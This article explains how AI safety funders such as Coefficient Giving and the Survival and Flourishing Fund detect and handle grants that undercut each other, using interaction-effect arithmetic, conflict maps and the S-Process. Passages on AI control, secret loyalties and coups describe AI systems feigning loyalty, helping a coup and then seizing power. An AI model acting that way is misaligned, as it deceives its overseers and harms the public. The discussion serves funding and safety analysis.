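# How funders handle AI safety grants that undercut each other

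## When do two AI safety grants undercut each other?

Two AI safety grants undercut each other when the success of one lowers the value of the other. AI safety grants pay for work that aims to reduce the harm advanced AI might do. They support technical research, policy advocacy, training programmes and, more recently, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A small number of foundations, donor advisers and pooled funds provide most of the money, so the same funder may well be paying for both grants. That funder has six options: map conflicts before it pays, ask critics to review a proposal, attach conditions to a grant, fund one project before the other, bring the two grantees together, or decline to fund one side.

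### From investigation to payment

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest of these funders. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages for a typical grant. An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, the investigator spends one to three months (four to six for complicated grants) examining the planned work, the case that it would have an impact, the likely difficulties, and what the grantee would do with smaller or larger sums. That case usually rests on a theory of change, the grantee's account of the steps by which its work should reduce harm. Managers and senior leadership then decide whether to give conditional approval, often within two weeks. A legally separate body carries out due diligence and pays the grant. Afterwards the investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly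 every six months, and a renewal requires a new investigation.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the bodies paying for grants include a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation and the Good Ventures Foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. But the decision is effectively made at conditional approval, since more than 99.5% of the grants that pass that stage have been funded. If nobody has noticed by then that two grants conflict, both will most likely be funded. The published list of topics for an investigation does not include a project's effect on other grantees, although investigators can still ask about it.

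### The main funders

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date, gives the following amounts for the nine largest funders. Most of the 2026 figures are estimates based on very different kinds of evidence.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026 estimate | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser and funder, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn | Its allocation for all catastrophic risks, not AI alone |
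| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | Over $130m in grants it said in June it was finalising, plus stated plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials that it has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m | Its ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m | A plan in a job posting |
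| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | Its main 2026 round only |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | An estimate |

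Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information. Some money appears in two rows, such as Coefficient Giving's funding for BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own. Manifund does not expect this double counting to make much difference. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160m grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research.

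With those cautions, all the rows in the digest, including four smaller funders, add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Funding is somewhat more concentrated than it looks from the list of names, because Moskovitz also funds Lightcone Commons and put up $29m of SFF's main 2026 round. SFF split that round among reviewers in a Main, a Freedom and a Fairness Track. One donor can therefore pay for two grants that undercut each other without any single organisation having approved both.

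### Competition and disagreement are different problems

Two AI safety grants undercut each other when one project's success would spoil the other's results even if both had all the money they needed. If enough money for both would remove the problem, the projects are only competing. Most applicants for AI safety money compete with each other. When the new funding site grantmaking.ai gave away $1m in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33 projects. Funding those 33 did not make the other 548 ideas less useful.

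Disagreement is also common and often harmless. In one call for proposals, Coefficient Giving told applicants that it expected many strong candidates to disagree with its own staff, who also disagree among themselves. Two researchers may have quite different expectations about when dangerous AI will arrive, or which safety method is most promising, and still produce results that anyone can use. Each may think the other is wasting time, which matters when a funder chooses between them, but it does not mean that either's work would damage the other's.

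Two grantees may also be on friendly terms, agree on nearly everything and still undercut each other without knowing it, because their projects have conflicting effects and neither has looked at the other's plans.

### The interaction effect

A little arithmetic makes the idea more precise. Let v(A) be the value of funding project A alone, compared with funding neither project, and let v(B) be the same for project B. Let V(A and B) be the value of funding both. Then

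V(A and B) = v(A) + v(B) + i

where i is the interaction effect: the difference between what the two grants achieve together and the sum of what each would achieve alone. If the projects do not affect each other, i is zero. If they help each other it is positive, and if they undercut each other it is negative.

Suppose, for illustration, that v(A) = 10, v(B) = 8 and i = −12. Funding both projects yields 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, which is less than the 10 from funding A alone. A funder that scored the two proposals separately and added the scores would expect 18.

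To see when B is worth adding, subtract v(A) from both sides:

V(A and B) − v(A) = v(B) + i

The left side is the change in value that B makes for a funder already committed to A, so adding B helps only if v(B) + i is above zero. In the example it is 8 − 12 = −4. With a milder conflict, say i = −5, B would still add 3 and the pair would be worth 13. Whether a conflict is a reason to turn a project down therefore depends on its size relative to the project's value. The bar is actually a little higher than zero, because the money has other uses. If the same sum would produce 2 units of value elsewhere, v(B) + i has to exceed 2.

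The answer can also depend on which grant already exists. With i = −9, the pair is worth 9, so a funder already paying for B (worth 8) gains 1 by adding A, but one already paying for A (worth 10) loses 1 by adding B.

Plain duplication also makes i negative. If two teams build the same test for deceptive behaviour in AI models, the second test adds little to the first. But it does not make the first test worse, so the loss is normally no more than the value of the duplicate. Funders should worry more about conflicts in which i is negative enough to make the pair worth less than one project alone. These are of roughly three kinds: opposite goals, objectionable means and harmful by-products.

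### Opposite goals

Two grantees have opposite goals when the outcomes they work for cannot both happen. The clearest case is lobbying for opposite rules. For example, a congressional commission has proposed that the United States merge its most advanced AI development into a single national project. The safety argument for this is that one government project might be better at keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and rival states. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, puts the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

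A funder might support one group lobbying for the merger and another lobbying against it, even though thinking the merger would be good seems to imply that a campaign against it is bad. This could happen in at least two ways. Different staff members may have scored the two grants using different beliefs about the world, in which case the scores are not on the same scale and nobody should add them up. Or the funder may believe that either one project with excellent security or several companies under strong common rules would be better than the current lack of direction. Each campaign is then worth funding alone, but funding both may produce only deadlock.

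How bad this is in practice depends on how much influence the two groups have and how absolute their positions are. Two modest advocacy grants may barely affect each other in a debate among governments and very large companies, in which case i would be close to zero. Forethought leaves some room for agreement, because it recommends safeguards against coups for any central project that does go ahead, and supporters of a merger could accept those safeguards.

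A similar contest may be starting over the legal status of AI systems. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, reports that some US states have already moved to ban AI personhood. A funder that paid for campaigns on both sides of such a bill would be making grants that undercut each other.

### Objectionable means

In other cases the grantees could accept each other's goals, but one uses methods that the other thinks may be morally wrong. The clearest example is AI control and AI welfare. Control researchers try to keep AI systems safe even if the systems are not trustworthy. They restrict what a system can do, monitor its output, and test whether it would misbehave given the chance, using staged situations that it may take for real. Welfare researchers ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally and, if so, how people should treat them. If some systems do have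 such interests, confining and deceiving them might wrong them.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine this problem in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), which is central to MINT Lab's review. They argue that common safety measures, such as constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare, and they want researchers to look for measures that promote both.

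Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, are more pessimistic. They think that if developers create systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. They suspect that not creating such systems, which would avoid the problem, is unrealistic and may not remain an option. *AI Welfare Risks*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, points to two sources of harm: restrictions on behaviour, and reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards some outputs and penalises others. It treats the tension with safety as only partial and proposes three tentative policies for AI companies.

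None of this settles how large i is for a given pair of grants. The interaction effect covers only what each project does to the other's results. If control methods harm AI systems, that harm lowers the value of the control project itself, whether or not anyone funds welfare research. But suppose a welfare group persuades companies to stop deceiving their models. Control researchers can then no longer run their staged tests. If regulators instead make such tests compulsory, the welfare group will find it much harder to get its proposal adopted. In both cases, one project undercuts the other because the two grantees want incompatible things from the same companies. A welfare project that only studies whether models have preferences would hardly interfere with control research.

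The direct harm to AI systems depends on whether they have interests, and opinions on that may shift over time. MINT Lab cites estimates of at least a 4.5% chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50% chance that it will exist by 2050. These estimates cover AI systems in general, so a funder should not simply apply them to the particular model a laboratory is testing. But if they are even roughly right, a control grant that seems almost harmless to the model today may seem more harmful at a later renewal.

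There are also good reasons to expect some mutual benefit. *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay on the two fields, accepts that there are genuine tensions between protecting humans and protecting AI systems, but rejects the idea that we must choose between them, because many of the best measures serve both. Research into the inner workings of models is a natural candidate, as it might reveal hidden goals and also provide evidence about whether a model has anything like preferences. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on both subjects, has also questioned the tension. According to a commenter's summary under *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact?*, he thinks that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. If so, control research that prevents a takeover would also serve the goals of welfare research, and i might turn out to be positive.

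Some funders support both AI safety and AI welfare. Macroscopic lists the prevention of AI misuse and AI welfare among its focus areas, and Longview Philanthropy has had a private fund for digital minds alongside its Frontier AI Fund. Whether grants in the two fields undercut each other is therefore a practical question for these funders, though this doesn't show that any two of their grants conflict.

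### Harmful by-products

A project can also undercut another through a side effect of its success, even if nobody objects to its goal or methods. The main worry of this sort is that reliable control of AI gives more power to whoever holds the system.

Forethought argues that even dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, and that these people's reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been an important check on power. Advanced AI could replace them with systems that are loyal to one person. The risk therefore exists whether or not researchers succeed at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), because aligned systems could still pursue one person's goals. Forethought also warns that leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that the systems appear to serve the public but actually serve the leaders. It also warns that a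 few people could end up with sole access to the strongest capabilities. Safety policy may contribute to this last danger, because companies will probably keep capabilities such as advanced hacking from the public, while their executives may still be able to demand full access.

A funder might pay one laboratory to make AI systems reliably controllable and another group to support whistleblowers at AI companies. If the laboratory succeeds, executives can hand more of the work to systems that obey them. Fewer employees will then see what is going on, so the whistleblower programme will protect the public less than it would have otherwise, which is a negative interaction effect. This combination is plausible, since the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, according to Manifund, covers both loss of control and power concentration, and its grantees include the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

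But anti-concentration work, meaning work to stop a company, state or small group from gaining unchecked power through AI, takes many forms, and the sign of i may differ among them. If the second group audits models for secret loyalties instead of supporting whistleblowers, better control methods could give it better tools, and the spread of obedient systems would make its audits more important. Many of Forethought's own proposals need good safety research. It wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how a model should behave, to improve how well models follow those documents, and to maintain security that holds even against senior executives. The rules against helping with coups would work only if developers could get their models to follow them.

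Some of Forethought's recommendations are still in tension with control research. Forethought would like autonomous military systems to judge whether an order is legal and sometimes to refuse it, even when a commander insists. Control researchers assume that the system's judgement may be untrustworthy, so they may be reluctant to give it that much discretion. Forethought also recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, which could make it harder for a grantee to contain dangerous capabilities.

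On the other hand, work against coups may help prevent an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI systems involved and cannot easily use other people to keep them in check. A misaligned system would then have a good opportunity to seize power. Forethought describes much the same sequence, in which AI systems pretend to be loyal, help a coup succeed for a while, and then take over from its leaders.

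## How can a funder find conflicts before it pays?

Conflict mapping means writing down what each grant would change, then checking whether any two grants push the same thing in opposite directions or whether one would remove something that another relies on. The best time to do this is before conditional approval, because Coefficient Giving funds almost everything that passes that stage. A search found no AI safety funder that publishes such a map, though some may keep one internally. A funder can borrow methods from forecasting, from companies that choose between research projects, and from studies of the United Nations' development goals.

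### The four steps

A funder could make a map as follows:

1. Write down each grant's theory of change in a few sentences, along with the conditions it relies on.
2. List the outcomes that would change if the grant succeeded, whether or not the grantee is aiming at them.
3. For each outcome, mark the direction of the change and how confident the investigator is about it.
4. Compare the grants pair by pair, looking for outcomes they move in opposite directions and for conditions that one needs and the other would remove.

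In the earlier example of a control laboratory and a whistleblower programme, the investigator might list next to the laboratory's intended outcome, with low confidence, the side effect that obedient systems will take over some sensitive work from employees. The programme's entry would include the condition that employees can see what their company is doing. The conflict shows up only if the investigator has written down both the side effect and the condition. Grantees naturally describe what they hope to achieve, so neither is likely to appear in a proposal unless the investigator asks.

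*Economic Models for R and D Project Selection* reports that people find interactions between projects hard to assess directly, so the lists are worth making even though it would be quicker just to ask whether two grants conflict. The paper proposes modeling how each project affects the firm's profits and working out the interactions from that. In its example, ignoring the interactions leads the firm to choose the wrong projects and divide its money wrongly, even if the projects have none of the usual kinds of overlap. A grantmaker has no equivalent of profit in which to add up every effect, so it has to use a list of outcomes instead.

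### What companies know about conflicting projects

*A model for the selection of interdependent R&D projects* (Aaker and Tyebjee, 1978) allows for three kinds of relationship between research projects: they may draw on the same resources, depend on each other technically, or affect the value of each other's contribution. Two safety grantees who want to hire the same few engineers have a resource problem, which more money or a larger pool of engineers might solve. Grants that undercut each other mostly do so in the third way, by reducing the value of each other's contribution.

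Some evidence suggests that companies lose value this way. *Valuing R&D Projects in a Portfolio* uses failures in drug development to estimate what individual projects are worth to pharmaceutical firms. A project was worth less if the firm had other projects aimed at the same market, or a build-up of projects that needed the same development resources. These are cases of duplication and crowding, so we can't infer from them how often one safety grant seriously damages another.

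Conflicts are harder to find when a funder approves grants throughout the year, because it also has to compare new proposals with projects that are already running. Dickinson, Thornton and Graves (2001), in *Technology portfolio management*, point out that existing selection methods work only if projects are independent and the organisation evaluates them all in one funding cycle. *Interdependencies among projects in project portfolio management*, a literature review, found many techniques for handling links between projects but no strong agreement on which to use, so funders have no standard method to copy from companies.

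### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is the closest thing to a ready-made method. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 to study how future events affect each other's chances. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that they first used it in a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card described a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they changed the probabilities of other events by following the instructions on the back of the card.

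In the full method, experts choose a set of events and estimate how likely each one is. Then, for every pair, they estimate how likely each event would become if the other occurred. For a funder, the events would be the results its grants are meant to produce.

Suppose that staff give a control team a 70% chance of producing a reliable test that uses staged situations (call this event C). They also give a welfare campaign a 50% chance of persuading companies to stop deceiving their models (event W). When a colleague asks how likely the test is if the campaign wins, they answer 20%. By the ordinary rules of probability,

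P(C) = P(W) × P(C if W) + P(not W) × P(C if not W)

Even if the test were certain to succeed whenever the campaign failed, its overall chance of success would be only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. So if the 70% was meant to take everything into account, the two estimates are inconsistent. For the overall chance to be 70%, the test would need at least a 40% chance of succeeding if the campaign succeeds. Either the staff forgot about the campaign when they scored the control proposal, or they overestimated the damage it would do. Gordon considers finding such inconsistencies one of the major benefits of the exercise.

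A computer can then run the table thousands of times. In each run it takes the events in random order, uses a random number to decide whether each one happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. The analyst can also make one event certain and see what changes. In Gordon's chemical industry example, making computer-based research certain cuts the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 13%. A funder could use the same technique to see how one grant's success would affect its other grants, including indirectly through a third grant. It could also change a doubtful estimate and rerun the table. If the results barely change, there is little point in spending more time on that estimate.

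Most funders probably don't need the simulation, because nearly all the numbers in it would be guesses. Gordon notes that nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. The method also covers only pairs of events, while some important effects may involve three or more.

### A simpler scale

A lighter version comes from research on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals and 169 more specific targets for 2030. *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals* (Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues, 2018) describes a scale from −3 to +3 for how progress on one target affects another. A score of +3 means progress on one automatically delivers progress on the other, and 0 means there is no significant link. A score of −1 means progress on one limits the options for reaching the other, −2 means it makes progress on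 the other more difficult, and −3 means it automatically harms the other.

These distinctions would help a grantmaker tell mild conflicts from severe ones. A rule requiring researchers to tell a model afterwards that a test was staged might score −1 for control research, since most tests could still go ahead in some form. A complete ban on staged tests might score −3 for a team whose only work is staged tests.

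Nilsson and colleagues also stress that an effect may be stronger in one direction than in the other, and that whether it is positive or negative can depend on circumstances. For example, higher farm productivity improves nutrition by raising incomes, but without proper monitoring, irrigation can create new habitats for the mosquitoes that carry malaria. For the same reason, an AI safety map would need to record the assumptions behind each score. Better control methods could have very different effects in a company with strong outside oversight than in one whose executives answer to nobody.

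### Control, welfare and anti-concentration work

The table below applies an even simpler version to three fields. Each cell shows how success in the row's field would affect what work in the column's field can achieve. A plus means it would help, a minus means it would harm, and a zero means it would make little difference. A question mark means the direction of the effect is unknown, usually because success would both help and harm and there is no good way to weigh the two. Where the row and column are the same field, the comparison is between two different grants in that field. All the marks are judgements that a well-informed person could dispute.

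| If this succeeds | Effect on control research | Effect on welfare research | Effect on anti-concentration work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | + Teams can reuse each other's tests and methods, although duplicates add little. | ? Compulsory staged tests would block some welfare reforms, but an AI takeover might wipe out all of them. | ? Obedient systems could replace employees who might resist their leaders, but better methods would help auditors to find secret loyalties. |
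| Welfare research | ? A ban on deceiving models would stop staged tests, but knowing more about what drives a model's behaviour could make it easier to control. | + Evidence about whether models have interests helps other groups to decide which protections to propose. | ? Systems with a right to refuse orders could hold back a would-be dictator, but legal rights for AI systems might strengthen the companies that train them. |
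| Anti-concentration work | + Audits and strict internal security make control measures harder to bypass, although sharing powerful capabilities would make containment harder. | 0 Most of this work, such as support for whistleblowers, has little to do with how companies treat their models. | ? Whistleblowers can tell auditors where to look, but good safeguards for a single national project could weaken a campaign against having one. |

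Each cell covers one direction only, so a funder that wants the interaction effect for a pair has to consider two cells together.

A funder could make a serious case for a plus in the cell on how welfare research affects control. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, will affect how the systems behave, whatever we conclude about the systems' moral status. Safety researchers would then have their own reasons to study these states. But the benefit depends on measuring the states, and other researchers doubt that this can be done. If they are right, control research gains little from welfare research and could still lose its staged tests.

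*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, includes a proposal to give AI systems contract, property and tort rights, which might serve both safety and welfare. The reasoning is that humans have a poor record of treating other beings well and probably won't make sacrifices to grant AI systems rights unless they gain something in return. Here the gain might be a lower risk of human extinction.

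A funder that compared only safety and welfare might therefore give the proposal two pluses. Considering the third field makes the proposal look less safe. If AI systems could own property, a company with secret influence over many of them might gain far more economic power than its accounts would show. This may be unlikely, but a funder would want to examine the risk before paying for a campaign.

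### A grant on coercive AI

A funder can find it just as hard to judge whether a single grant will help or harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, granted 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025–26 to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. Her project aims to develop practical measures of the capabilities that would let an AI system coerce others, and to model the risks at different levels of capability. In its description of the grant, the foundation warns that strong coercive capabilities could cause large-scale harm through misuse. It adds that some of the same capabilities are essential for cooperation, for instance because they make commitments more credible. The ability to commit to a threat would probably also help an AI system make promises that others can trust.

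If Hatz's measurements work and developers use them to train coercive capabilities out of their models, misuse should fall, but the models may also become worse at making commitments that others believe. This could hurt a project such as Eugene Vinitsky's at New York University, which the same foundation is funding with $150,974. That project will evaluate AI agents partly on whether they can form stable coalitions with unknown partners in a game called Welfare Diplomacy. Developers might instead use the measurements to separate harmful coercion from useful commitment, which would benefit both projects.

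An investigator could deal with this by listing two outcomes. The first would be a decrease in misuse of coercive AI, marked with moderate confidence. The second would be a change in the credibility of AI commitments, marked as uncertain because it depends on what developers do with the results. This uncertainty would be no reason to reject the grant, but the note would remind the investigator to ask at the next check-in who is using the measurements and for what.

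### The number of pairs

The fourth step takes the most time. A set of n grants contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of grants roughly quadruples the work. The times below assume five minutes per pair and a 40-hour week.

| What the funder compares | Number | Pairs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's grants in 2025 | 89 | 3,916 | About 8 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving's listed AI safety grants in 2025 | 226 | 25,425 | About a year |
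| Research agendas | 10 | 45 | Under 4 hours |

Scoring each direction separately doubles the number of judgements. Gordon counts them this way and gets 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty, and he warns that the experts may well tire before they finish. Most cross-impact studies include between ten and forty events.

*Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda* (Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues, 2017) shows what a careful exercise can involve. The researchers scored how 34 of the 169 UN targets affect one another in Sweden, which took 1,122 judgements. The four of them divided these equally, wrote a note on every score that was not straightforward, and then checked all the scores together. They thought covering all 169 targets, which would take 28,392 judgements, was probably not feasible. They also accept that other experts might score the effects differently.

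Once a map exists, a funder can avoid much of this work by comparing a new proposal only with the grants already on it. For a portfolio of 226 grants, that would take about 19 hours per proposal. This is a lot of time for a small grant, but not for one that an investigator already spends one to three months on.

The funder can also sort its grants by outcome and compare only those that affect the same one. If twelve grants make a certain regulation more likely and three make it less likely, the funder has 36 opposing pairs to check. This method misses conflicts over outcomes and conditions that nobody thought to list.

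### Agendas or individual grants?

A funder that compares ten agendas instead of hundreds of grants may miss important differences between grants within an agenda. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes a similar argument about causes in its announcement of the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It argues that a funder that starts from its general picture of a cause can easily overlook differences between the specific interventions that donors pay for, such as campaigns for cage-free laws. Even within one cause, it points out, interventions differ dramatically in their cost-effectiveness, their risk of doing harm and how soon they have an effect.

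This argument is about which projects are most worth funding, but it applies at least as strongly to conflicts. For example, the question mark for the effect of control research on anti-concentration work covers both whistleblower programmes (probably a minus) and audits for secret loyalties (probably a plus). A funder that used one mark for the whole field could miss a conflict with whistleblower programmes and an opportunity in audits.

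The agendas are also somewhat arbitrary. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of research in the field, puts a lot of the most interesting work under "miscellaneous" and says its categories may be wrong.

Rethink Priorities uses its model to score funds, partly because the funds already vet their own grants and partly because it does not yet have the capacity to assess a wide range of individual interventions. It bases each fund's score on the interventions the fund supports, and it is working on adding specific interventions to the model. Because the model scores each fund separately, it does not seem designed to detect whether the grantees of two funds get in each other's way.

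An AI safety funder could make a similar compromise by comparing agendas first and looking at individual grants only where a pair of agendas gets a minus or a question mark. If Coefficient Giving's 226 grants were spread evenly over ten agendas, checking one agenda's grants against another's would take about 500 comparisons. Flagging five of the 45 pairs of agendas would therefore mean about 2,500 comparisons, a tenth of the number needed to check every pair of grants. Checking for conflicts within each agenda would add about 2,400 more.

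But this saves time only if most pairs of agendas look harmless. In the table of three fields, every pair has a question mark in at least one direction, so the funder would have to go through all the grants anyway. Sorting by outcome is probably better, with a quick comparison of agendas to check for outcomes that nobody listed.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can put together a rough map from public grant lists. The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes a paragraph on most of its projects, which is enough for an outsider to raise the question about coercive capabilities. For grants with thinner descriptions, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* gives a theory of change for many research agendas, and an outsider can start from the one that seems to fit. *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had matched safety organisations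 to the AI failures they are trying to prevent, but it had drawn no replies. A list of those matches would show gaps in coverage rather than conflicts, but it would provide much of the material for the first step.

Outsiders may notice conflicts that funders miss, because they can combine several funders' grant lists. Pairing each of SFF's 89 grants with each of Coefficient Giving's 226 gives 20,114 pairs, none of which would appear on a map of either funder's grants alone.

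However, public lists are incomplete, and each grant missing from a list of 226 leaves 226 pairs unchecked. Coefficient Giving's database, for example, lacks the Redwood Research money. Redwood works on AI control, so a map made from the database would leave out much of the control research that Coefficient Giving supports. As of July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's list lacked four grants that the foundation had already made that year. Even when a general support grant is listed, an outsider can't tell which projects it pays for, because the recipient may spend it on any of its work. And most grants appear on a list only after the funder has approved them, so an outsider who spots a conflict will usually be too late to influence anything before the next renewal.

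## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund divide money among reviewers who disagree?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets each of its reviewers direct a share of a donor's money, and an algorithm sends that share to the applicants the reviewer values most. SFF calls the reviewers Recommenders and the procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Recommenders discuss the applications but don't have to agree on which ones to fund, so two Recommenders with opposite views can each fund their own side with the same donor's money. That donor has mostly been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

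### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) guarantees a place in a round only to applicants that have received a Speculation Grant. These are quick early grants made by Speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. Recommenders can add other applicants but rarely do, and over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. SFF later subtracts the Speculation Grant from the amount the Recommenders decide on. If the Speculation Grant was larger, the applicant keeps all of it. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety received $433,911 from Speculators, and the Recommenders later settled on $289,000.

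Some of the money therefore goes out before the Recommenders have finished comparing applications. The totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) imply that Speculation Grants were about $6.7m of the $34.9m that SFF expected to distribute, or almost a fifth. If a Recommender notices during the round that two applicants conflict, it is too late to change those grants.

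Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each one they evaluate, they enter a marginal utility function, which is their estimate of how valuable it would be to give that applicant each additional dollar. In 2021 they set this function by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve in between.

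The Recommenders then meet several times. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, they choose topics by approval voting (each can vote for any number), discuss their evaluations, and update their functions. The software recalculates the grants as they go. After the last meeting they can't change anything.

The donor enters similar functions for the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. The algorithm then hands out the budget in small steps ($1,000 each in 2021). At each step, the money goes to the Recommender the donor most wants to defer to, and from there to the applicant that Recommender values most. As an applicant receives more money, everyone values its next dollar less, no matter who directed the earlier money.

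The donor can change his functions and rerun the calculation to see what would happen if he trusted different people, which is where the word "simulation" comes from. He can also make final adjustments to the amounts and make grants that the S-Process didn't recommend.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $400,000 to divide between the control laboratory and the whistleblower programme from the earlier example. The two Recommenders are Ana and Ben, and the steps are $100,000 each to keep the arithmetic simple.

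| Value of each successive $100,000 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, according to Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Whistleblower programme, according to Ana | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Laboratory, according to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower programme, according to Ben | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Deferring to Ana, according to the donor | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Deferring to Ben, according to the donor | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

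The donor values deferring to Ana at 8 and to Ben at 5, so he starts with Ana. She gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which she values at 6, against 4 for the whistleblower programme. The donor still prefers Ana for the second step (6 against 5), and she chooses the laboratory again. Deferring to Ana a third time is worth only 4 to the donor, so he turns to Ben (5), who funds the programme. The last step goes to Ana (4 against 3), and she chooses the laboratory because she values a third payment to it at 4 and a second payment to the programme at 3.

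The laboratory gets $300,000 and the programme gets $100,000. Ben's opinion that the laboratory is worthless doesn't affect what it receives. If the donor trusted Ana and Ben equally, each would direct $200,000 to their favourite.

Since 2024 SFF has also included a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated reviewer that uses the average of the real Recommenders' functions. In the example, the averages are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for the laboratory and 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 for the programme. If the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed the whole $400,000, the programme would get $300,000 and the laboratory $100,000.

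| Who directs the $400,000 | Laboratory | Whistleblower programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, with the donor trusting Ana more | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Ana and Ben equally | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Ben's low opinion of the laboratory counts against it only when the algorithm uses the average. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $3.58m, about a tenth of the total, so averages had fairly little influence on the round.

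### One enthusiast is enough

SFF says it designed the S-Process to generally favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over projects that all of them are excited to fund. It warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion.

One argument for the design is that committees tend to agree on safe choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part in four SFF rounds, expects in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that new donors will by default give a lot to safe, easily understood options and miss strange or small opportunities. He thinks wider use of the S-Process could reduce this problem. The design also suits Tallinn's way of giving, which Oliver Habryka describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) as recruiting people with quite different perspectives and giving them a lot of freedom. The results have ranged from advocacy for the legal rights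 of rivers to research on longevity.

However, a rule that gives money to anyone with one enthusiast also makes it easier for both halves of an undercutting pair to get through. Suppose that each of twelve Recommenders has a 10% chance of being excited about project A and a 10% chance of being excited about project B, but nobody is ever excited about both. If their opinions are independent, the chance that both projects find at least one enthusiast is

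1 − 2 × 0.9¹² + 0.8¹² ≈ 0.50

With only one Recommender, the chance would be zero. Real Recommenders influence each other, and an enthusiast may run out of money before reaching a project, so the true figure could be quite different. Adding Recommenders with more varied views makes a donor more likely to fund both sides of a dispute. A donor may want this, for instance because he doesn't know which side is right, but the S-Process will do it even if he doesn't want it, unless somebody intervenes.

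### No place for the interaction effect

The S-Process also appears to have no input for the interaction effect, i. Each function covers one applicant. Let F(x) be the total value that a Recommender assigns to giving A x dollars, and let G(y) be the same for giving B y dollars. The value of funding both is then

V(x to A and y to B) = F(x) + G(y)

There is no third term, so the algorithm always treats i as zero. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of several such sums has no third term either.

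SFF's process appears to give Recommenders no way to enter a value for a pair of applicants. This is an inference from descriptions by SFF and its Recommenders, none of which mention such an option, though the software could have features they don't describe. Mowshowitz reports that the core process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary round. He also complains that the marginal value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, and he doesn't see how to avoid this without making the process even more complicated. His complaint fits the inference, since a Recommender worried about a conflict between applicants would have to include that worry in the same number as everything else.

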